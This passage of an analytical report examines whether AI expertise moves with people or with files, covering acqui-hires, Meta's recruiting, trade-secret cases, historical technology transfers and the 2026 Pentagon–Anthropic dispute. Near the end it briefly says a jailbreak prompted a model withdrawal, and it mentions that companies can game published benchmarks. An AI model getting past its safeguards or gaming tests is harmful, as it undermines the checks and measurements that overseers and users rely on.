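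Microsoft told the regulator that it licensed Inflection's technology so that its new employees could use what they knew without risk of a lawsuit, and that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users. The $620 million licence fee also had to satisfy Inflection's investors, who got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in, according to Kazimirov (2025), in *Mergers & Cooptive Acquisitions*. The fee is therefore a poor guide to what the weights and code would have sold for without the staff.

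The CMA concluded that intellectual property in this field is unlikely to keep its value unless a capable team keeps developing it. It also thought that Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how, priorities and ways of working, which it could not have got by hiring the same number of engineers one by one. This is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. But the regulator had jurisdiction only if Microsoft had acquired a business, so it had a reason to stress the team's value. Microsoft had a reason to understate it, and argued that it had merely recruited people who each chose to change jobs. The regulator cleared the deal anyway, because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

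Inflection kept its models, its code and the right to license them to anyone, but it still needed its former engineers, on loan from Microsoft, to help new staff keep things running. By August 2024 it was limiting free use of Pi to save chips and had turned to selling AI to businesses.

Google and Amazon made similar deals that summer:

| | Microsoft and Inflection | Amazon and Adept | Google and Character |
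|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 19 March 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 2 August 2024 |
| Who moved | Almost all the staff | The remaining founders and about two-thirds of the staff | Both founders and 30 researchers, out of about 130 staff |
| Reported payment | $650 million | Not disclosed | $2.7 billion |
| The team's new work | Microsoft's Copilot and its own models | Amazon's Nova models | Google's Gemini models |
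| The start-up's new business | AI for businesses | AI agents | Chatbot characters run on open models |

All three licences were non-exclusive, so the start-ups could sell the same technology to the buyers' competitors. Amazon's licence covered Adept's datasets as well as its AI systems, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*. The non-exclusive terms are only weak evidence that the buyers did not prize the technology. A buyer that did would normally want to keep it from others, but an exclusive licence might have attracted more attention from regulators.

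After the deals, Google put Character's researchers to work on Gemini, Amazon had Adept's team build new models, and Microsoft's recruits eventually trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch. None of the three buyers based its main models on what it had licensed, though Google at least already had better ones.

The start-ups are a rough test of the reverse case, in which a company keeps the files and loses the people. All three gave up competing to build general-purpose models. But they were probably heading that way already. Training had become very expensive, and Kazimirov thinks Inflection's founders may have realised they were falling behind. A start-up that was doing well would also have been less likely to let its team go.

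Google's hiring of Noam Shazeer, Character's co-founder and one of the inventors of the Transformer, also turned out to be temporary. The deal made him a technical leader of Gemini, but he left for OpenAI about two years later, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* recounts. Google kept whatever he had built or taught his colleagues.

### Meta hires from its rivals

Meta tried the same thing on a larger scale after its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. In June it paid over $14 billion for a stake in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg named eleven other recruits in his memo announcing the group, seven of them from OpenAI. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and so had the knowledge Suleyman had sought on his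 call.

The pay was very high, though some of the figures are disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that not all of the money was a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had left Ai2 to start a company, accepted about $250 million over four years. That is about six days of the rent that Anthropic initially agreed to pay SpaceX for computing power.

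Part of what Meta bought lost value at once. According to Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, Google had been Scale's largest customer, and both Google and OpenAI ended their contracts because they feared that Meta, as a part-owner of Scale, would learn about their work.

The group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the memo. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 52 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and ranked it among the top five models it had measured. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark was weaker at coding and at working as an agent.

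Meta then improved its models quickly. Version 1.1 scored 53 in July, version 1.2 scored 57 in August, and the strongest form of version 1.3 scored 62 on 2 September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) shows that only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (66) and Opus 5 (63) scored higher. Wang told Bloomberg that the model was "competitive" with Fable 5.1. Wheatley's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) treats that claim with some caution because companies can easily game published tests.

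By late October Meta was further behind. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the index, with 60% of it based on private questions or answers that companies cannot train on. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, and Google's best model scored 50. Meta's Muse Wonder, released on 12 October, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That was two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

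Some of this change came from the test itself. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* page now lists a score of 37 for the same model that scored 62 in September. The harder version of the test lowered scores in general, so the drop does not show that Meta had trained for the old tests. Rivals had also released stronger models in the meantime. Meta does better among cheap models, where Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task.

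Meta therefore went from a disappointing model to one near the front in about 17 months, then failed to keep up with the leaders. That speed suggests the hiring worked, but Meta changed several other things at the same time.

### People, compute and money

Zuckerberg said in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, a cluster bigger than any he had heard of elsewhere. Few labs could have matched that, yet the model was poor. Something other than a shortage of chips must have held Meta back, and new researchers and new management are the obvious candidates for what fixed the problem.

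But the new group also had far more compute than the old one. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, most of it for data centres and the machines in them. The company trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre with more than three times the capacity of Colossus 1. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the model's better performance on unfamiliar tasks to its larger and stronger base model, whose size and strength depend mostly on compute.

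Researchers and computing power are hard to separate because each attracts the other. Researchers choose employers partly for their access to chips, as Axios notes, so a company with little compute would have had trouble hiring the same people even at the same pay. Researchers who joined Meta in 2025 could also read papers by DeepSeek and ByteDance that did not exist when Meta planned Llama 4.

Meta also describes a "ground-up overhaul", in which it rebuilt its training software from first principles. The recruits evidently did more than add rivals' techniques to the Llama recipe. Much of Meta's earlier work was of limited use to them, as expected under path dependence, so hiring them also meant spending months on rebuilding.

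Two younger labs started with experienced people and no old systems to replace:

| Group | Formed | First model on general release | Reached the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | March 2024, when Claude 3 Opus led public voting on Chatbot Arena |
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok, first offered in November 2023 | February 2025, when Grok 3 led the same ranking |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | September 2026, when Muse Spark 1.3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index |

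Anthropic is the best evidence for the value of people. Its founders had left OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had led research and Tom Brown had been the first author of the paper on GPT-3. In the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they finished training a first version of Claude but did not release it. By then Anthropic had raised about $700 million, a small sum by later standards. The founders could rebuild what they had helped to invent without OpenAI's weights, but this took them about 18 months, and they needed nearly two more years to overtake OpenAI in the rankings.

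xAI got there in 19 months. Its twelve founders included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, but their first model was only comparable to GPT-3.5, which was already a year old. Grok 3 came after Musk built Colossus, and xAI said that the model used ten times as much compute as the one before it. In xAI's case, good people with moderate compute produced a respectable model, and the same lab with enormous compute produced a leading one. Half of the founders had left by February 2026.

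The later groups were faster and had more money, but each could also learn from more published research than the one before, so these three cases can't show how much of the speed came from money. The groups' endpoints also differ, because people's votes and benchmark scores measure different things.

Hiring from the leading lab is a quick way to get know-how, but DeepSeek shows that a capable team with enough chips and published papers can manage without it. DeepSeek had little chance to hire experienced staff from OpenAI or Google, yet it produced R1 within months of OpenAI's o1. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never studied or worked outside China.

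Recruits may also be worth less to a new employer than they were to the old one. Axios points out that research depends on trust and long-standing teams, and several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Each person who leaves takes away part of the team's collective knowledge and can take Meta's methods to a rival.

### What an employee may take along

California law makes it easy for researchers to move between labs. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop people from practising their profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic the next working day. British courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain away from rivals for up to a year while still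 paying them. The best AI model may keep its lead for only a few months, so a year is a long delay.

Trade-secret law limits what a researcher can use at a new lab. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't cover general skill and experience. But it can apply to what a researcher remembers as well as to copied files, because a secret formula remains a trade secret even if somebody memorizes it.

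DeepSeek's work on R1 illustrates the difference between a trade secret and ordinary skill. The clipping value of 10 could have been a trade secret until DeepSeek published it. The habit of checking whether a model's answers are becoming too similar would have been ordinary skill, and an engineer who had it could have found a workable value at another lab. Some American states let a judge bar people from a new job if they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. California's courts have rejected this rule, so an employer there has to show that someone took or used a secret, or threatened to.

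In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away its staff to obtain source code and plans for running data centres. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She did so because xAI had described former employees who took files, but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI told them to do so or used what they took. Apple has since sued OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and its accusation is more direct. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

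Theft is easier to prosecute when it leaves a trail of files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to his personal account in 2022 and 2023. He copied their contents into a notes program on his laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

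The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them together. Ding had meanwhile founded a company in China. One of its documents, quoted in the indictment, mentioned experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The charges did not require prosecutors to show that Ding's company had built anything comparable, so the case did not establish whether it could. If he had left with only his experience, he could have worked for almost any rival in California.

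Merger law could slow deals to hire whole teams. The CMA decided that hiring a team for its know-how can count as a merger even if the buyer takes nothing else, and the US Federal Trade Commission has announced an investigation of such deals. American agencies can ask a court to block a merger, but Kazimirov points out that they can't get an order stopping people from changing jobs.

### Know-how in the logs of AI agents

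Some researchers think their skills will not command such prices for long, because AI systems are taking over more of the work of building models. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left the company in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve later AI systems.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, which changes what they have on file. An engineer who tries six settings and keeps one may never write down why the other five failed. An agent doing the same work produces a log of its instructions, commands, results and often some of its reasoning. Much of the relational knowledge that Microsoft wanted from OpenAI, and that Kimi's hosts had to get from Moonshot, would then exist as text that a licensee could ask for in a contract or a thief could copy.

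Labs still rely on people to direct this work. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to them, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The figure does not measure how much the humans did, because it includes both approving a plan and rescuing a failed run, and perhaps only the rescue requires rare skill.

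Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs (about 55), compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match or beat the model's score about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

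The test is small and covers only safety research. Its labels are based on what experts preferred, which may differ from what would have succeeded. Still, the newer models did no better on the test, even though they were much stronger at coding and mathematics. A lab that copied a rival's agent logs would get records of thousands of experiments, most of them probably failures or dead ends, and would still need people who could tell which results were worth following up.

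## Earlier attempts to copy or seize technology: lasers, German industry and nuclear weapons

The earliest British patents, in the fifteenth century, were meant to attract foreign craftsmen who would teach their trade to local apprentices (O'Reagan, 2014, *Science, Technology, and Know-How*). Rulers evidently believed that a skilled person knew things that a written description left out. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins found a case that could test this belief, in which several groups were trying to build the same thing and he could find out what information each group had.

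### The TEA laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes physicists learning to build a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The TEA laser avoids this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the tube instead of along it. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running early in 1968 but kept it secret for two years.

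In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each who else was working on it. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations, but found no others. He interviewed staff, toured the laboratories, and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. Success was easy to recognise, because the laser either worked or didn't. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the failures.

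Most of the British groups learned that the laser existed from a note in *New Scientist*. A journal article followed in June 1970, and preprints and internal reports also circulated. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Laboratories learned to build one by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff with a group that already had a working laser. Of the 12 links that Collins traced, four involved somebody moving for a long period. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

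Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing information. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British groups that saw each other as competitors answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing.

The Canadians could not have written a complete manual anyway, because they didn't know everything that mattered. The lead from the laser's large capacitor to the top electrode must be short, because a long lead has too much inductance, which slows the rise of the current. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that anyone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram, which shows how the parts connect but not how long the wires are, would naturally put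 such a heavy object on the bench.

Builders could also aim for more precision than a laser needed. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to match it very precisely. A British group found them impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000.

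The study leaves open whether someone could have built the laser from papers alone, though it is often cited as proof that nobody could. A group that got stuck could telephone someone, so few had reason to persist with the literature. Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without any help. A British defence laboratory and a French one built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did. A later article gave more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors. Collins also acknowledged that a new experimental field was "untypically suitable" for illustrating his argument.

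### German industry after 1945

At the end of the Second World War, the Allies tried to transfer the technology of an entire country, Germany. Their investigators copied patents, blueprints and trade secrets, removed equipment, and recruited or deported scientists. The best-known programme, Operation Paperclip, brought Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers to the United States. It was only a small part of the effort, according to *Stealing Nazi Science*, a talk to physicists.

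Microfilm made the papers look especially valuable, because one set could be copied for any number of companies, and Britain planned to share its findings with the United States this way. A company could learn from the papers which process a German competitor used and decide whether to pursue it, but running the process often took practical experience that the papers didn't supply. O'Reagan finds that this difficulty pushed the British programme away from documents and towards "know-how", which sometimes meant hiring the Germans who had it. The change caused friction with the Americans, because Britain couldn't share an engineer's experience by sending a copy, as it could with a blueprint.

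French officials doubted from the start that technology could be moved easily. They compared moving a scientist, or even a whole laboratory, to cutting off a tree's roots to transplant it. France therefore left most German researchers where they were and promoted joint institutes and business ties. The Soviet Union also used German specialists in Germany at first, but in October 1946 it moved whole teams east by train almost overnight, with their families, possessions and laboratories. O'Reagan attributes the change to diplomatic concerns, because Soviet officials feared being accused of keeping German war industry alive.

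Historians disagree about how much the Western Allies gained. O'Reagan (2019), in *Taking Nazi technology*, called his chapter on the American programmes "High Hopes, Narrow Gains", and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019) also describes the haul as fairly limited. The earlier historian John Gimbel thought the American and British takings might have been worth close to $10 billion, a figure Soviet officials used at the time. Both assessments could be right, because the material may have been worth more in Germany than it was to the foreign companies that tried to use it.

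Narrow gains don't prove that the papers were hard to use, either, because Germany may have had less to teach. Its technical lead had shrunk before the war, partly because the Nazis had driven out many researchers, and American industry was already more productive. Some investigators were disappointed by what they found in German plants. The transfer of rocketry, where Germany was ahead, went much better. The US Army took parts for about a hundred V-2 missiles, tons of documents and more than a hundred engineers, so its success doesn't show which of these were necessary.

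The effect of seizing documents is easier to measure in an earlier case. During the First World War, the US government confiscated German chemical patents and licensed many of them to American companies. In 2012 the economists Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that patenting by American inventors rose about 20% more in fields where companies received these licences than in similar fields where they didn't, although the effect took years to build up. In the meantime, the chemical company DuPont struggled to make dyes and recruited chemists from Germany.

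### Judgement in nuclear weapons design

The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project expected the hard part of building an atomic bomb to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

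*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of several weapons programmes and on designers' recollections. Designers use computer programs that simplify what happens in an explosion, so they have to judge when to believe the results. They developed that judgement by working with older designers and comparing predictions with nuclear tests. If design work stops and nobody trains a new generation, the judgement disappears as the designers retire. A country that later wanted new weapons would have to reinvent part of the technology, so the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons in an "important (though qualified) sense".

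An American experiment suggests the opposite. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information. Three took part, and by April 1967, after three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently found credible. But when they wanted to test an idea with explosives, they described the experiment in writing and weapons scientists sent back the likely result. They also never had to build the bomb, the task for which Los Alamos had needed most of its engineers.

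Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that disagreements over what tacit knowledge about nuclear weapons consists of, and how much it matters, tend to follow social interests. A weapons laboratory can cite the fragility of its skills as a reason to fund new designs. Supporters of disarmament can welcome the same fragility, and Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

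### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American warheads, including the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, found that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. The NNSA considered a substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

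The new team reconstructed the process from historical records, but its Fogbank was purer than the original and did not work as intended, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article in a Los Alamos journal. In the 1980s, an impurity had survived purification and slightly altered the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that alteration. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled the impurity, and the modern purification removed more of it. When the engineers finally understood what it did, they worked out how much the process needed and added it deliberately.

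The retired staff could not have explained this, because they hadn't known it. They had had similar production failures but hadn't traced them to the impurity. Better records would have helped only if they had described the old materials and purification in enough detail for the new team to reproduce both exactly.

GAO estimated that the programme ran a year late and cost an extra $69 million, with $22 million spent on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on a substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited. Lost knowledge was only part of the cause. The agency had also opened its new Fogbank plant about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, and had made too little use of the pilot plant. GAO points out that the plant's delay was almost exactly as long as the programme's.

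The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces a statement in which the NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe and conceded only that the work was harder because experienced staff had left. That is hard to reconcile with GAO's findings, but the agency did recover quickly. It discovered the faulty batches in March 2007 and was producing good Fogbank by spring 2008. The $22 million was less than 1% of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA then expected the W76 refurbishment to cost.

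Another closed plant, Rocky Flats in Colorado, left much better records. The plant turned out plutonium pits, which form the cores of nuclear weapons, by the thousand, and its workers kept detailed records of how they carried out each step. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that it still uses those records to guide its decisions. Even with them, restarting production was difficult. Rocky Flats stopped making pits in 1989, and Los Alamos did not certify a new one for the stockpile until 2007, partly because it could no longer confirm its work with a nuclear test.

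### The Soviet copy of the B-29

Copying everything is one way to deal with features that nobody understands. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was neutral in the war with Japan, kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to set aside his own bomber and reproduce the B-29 as exactly as possible. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, used another for flight tests and training, and kept the third intact for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

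With a complete aircraft, engineers could check details that a drawing might leave out, such as where a cable ran or how thick a bracket was, and measure any part again when they had doubts. But a finished part does not show how it was made, so Soviet industry had to develop its own ways of making many of the alloys, plastics and electronic components. By most accounts, about 900 factories and institutes took part.

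Even sheet metal was difficult to copy. American sheets came in fractions of an inch, such as one-sixteenth (1.5875 millimetres), while Soviet mills rolled metal to metric sizes. Rounding up every sheet would have made the aircraft too heavy, and rounding down would have weakened it, so engineers had to recalculate the strength of the structure and choose a thickness for each place. The Tu-4 ended up only about 1% heavier than the original.

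Tupolev used an engine from Arkady Shvetsov's design bureau instead of copying the American one. The bureau had built American Wright engines under licence in the 1930s and had developed larger ones since, so it could supply its own engine, fitted with a copy of the American turbocharger. The Tu-4 also carried Soviet guns. An industry with less experience would have had to copy more parts that it didn't understand.

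The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew 23 months after Stalin ordered it. Boeing had needed about two years from its prototype contract to the B-29's first flight in September 1942. Having three finished aircraft to copy therefore saved the Soviet Union very little time compared with Boeing, but it let a less advanced industry keep to a similar schedule. The design was already ageing when the Tu-4 entered service in 1949, and soon afterwards Soviet-built jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea. But the copying had also forced Soviet suppliers to modernise, and in 1952 Tupolev's bureau flew two much more advanced bombers of its own, the Tu-16 and the Tu-95.

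### Espionage and the Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet bomb programme had excellent documents but no American bomb to take apart. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The bomb the Soviet Union tested on 29 August 1949 closely followed the American design. A few weeks earlier, the CIA had estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

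Lavrenti Beria, the security chief in charge of the Soviet bomb project, worried that the intelligence from Fuchs might be a trap, and let only a few people know where it came from. Other scientists repeated the calculations and experiments without knowing that the answers already existed. The project's leaders knew from the documents which approach would work, and its physicists were good enough to check the details. The physicists were also working on their own design, which they tested in 1951. It was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful.

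This history can be consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, because the copy still took four years from the start of the crash programme in August 1945, while the Manhattan Project had needed about three. But the Soviet timetable depended mostly on plutonium. The country had little uranium at first, and it had to find ore, build reactors, and develop a way to separate the plutonium. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the project, many of them prisoners. Yuli Khariton, who led the weapon design, recalled that uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year. If the designers were waiting for plutonium, the four years are weak evidence that the design itself was hard to transfer.

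The historian David Holloway estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, so Fuchs and the other spies saved it perhaps two or three years. The documents saved that much time for a state that already had first-rate physicists and was willing to commit almost any resources to producing plutonium.

### What it costs to write knowledge down

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that people describe far too much knowledge as tacit. In their view, most of it stays unwritten because writing it down isn't worth the expense. If a manual costs *K* to produce and saves each of *n* later users an amount *s*, it is worth producing when *ns* is greater than *K*. Only a handful of groups wanted a TEA laser in 1970, so *n* was small, and the people who could have written the manual would not have received the savings. Rocky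 Flats, by contrast, made thousands of plutonium pits to strict standards, so it had strong reason to record its methods.

The same reasoning applies to rediscovery. A missing detail stops only those who lack the resources to look for it, and the NNSA found Fogbank's impurity about a year after making the problem a priority. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concludes that remaking the material took only "some emphasis". That understates the failures, though they were eventually fixed.

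Collins later conceded much of this. His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) examines a Russian measurement of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. The quality factor, *Q*, is 2π times the energy stored in the crystal divided by the energy lost in each cycle, so a high *Q* means that the crystal rings for a long time. Western groups had failed for years to match the Russians' high values. One of the Russians' techniques was to grease the thread that held the crystal, sometimes by running it across the bridge of the nose.

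Collins separated five reasons why such knowledge fails to travel. The examples here come partly from the other histories:

| Kind of knowledge | Why the receiver lacks it | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The owner withholds it, or a journal has no room for it | Details that competing laser groups kept back | Payment, trust or espionage |
| Mismatched salience | The owner doesn't realise that the receiver needs to hear it | Where to put the laser's capacitor | A visit, or better questions |
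| Ostensive | Words convey it badly, but a demonstration works | How much grease to put on the thread | Watching someone do it |
| Unrecognised | The owner does something important without knowing it | The impurity in Fogbank | Exact copying, or research |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | Speaking one's own language grammatically | Long practice among people who can do it |

Uncognised knowledge is the only kind that cannot be written down until someone understands how people do the task. For the other kinds, Collins and the economists differ mainly over how much time and money the remedy takes. It can take a long time. Western laboratories did not match the Russian sapphire measurement until the summer of 1999, 20 years after the original, and Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of that delay.

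## Government seizure: the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can put more money and force behind a transfer than any rival lab. In February 2026 the US Department of War, usually called the Pentagon, threatened to use some of that force against Anthropic, whose Claude models the armed forces were already using. The dispute has produced two conflicting court rulings and a public record of what a lab still controls after a customer has its model.

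### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

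On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because using the Act would mean treating a company he had called a danger as indispensable.

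Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. He was asking for the same service on different terms, and nobody asked Anthropic to give its training recipe, data or staff to another lab.

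### Two courts and a frozen model

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 supply-chain law that covers "any person" |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures in March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
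| Main ruling | Struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans on 27 August | Upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic's control over Claude's behaviour was a risk, whatever its motives |

Much of the argument concerned what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic gave the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence. A deployed Claude model also never changes by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one.

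The Pentagon could therefore run Claude without Anthropic's continuing help, but it depended on Anthropic for improved versions. The Washington judges counted this dependence against the company. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). His majority opinion held that the Pentagon could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Each new version would bring whatever behaviour Anthropic had trained into it.

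The three-month figure was a judge's remark, not a finding, but it is close to the longest lead any model since GPT-4 has held on Epoch AI's index. Both courts accepted that the next Claude has to come from the people who made the last one, although they disagreed about the law.

Lawyers still disagree about how far the 2018 law extends. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought it covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or be designated a threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

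On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while civilian agencies can still use it.

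### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, while both cases were pending, the government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as a directive to halt foreign use. Anthropic shut off both models the same day. It may have had little choice, since an online service can't easily tell which users are foreign. Masnick (2026) writes that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

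The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic kept its weights, methods and staff throughout, and no other lab received them. The order worked within hours because nobody has to learn anything to switch off a service. The government's power to stop a lab is therefore poor evidence that it can make another lab do the same work.

### What US law could reach

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. At the time of the dispute, it clearly let the president make a company accept defence orders and put them ahead of its other business.

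Lawyers dispute whether such an order could have changed what Anthropic sold. The act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that a version of Claude retrained to refuse less was a new product. The government could have answered that it wanted the existing model with two clauses removed from the contract. No court has had to decide the question. In either case, a priority order delivers a product to the government without giving the supplier's methods to a competitor.

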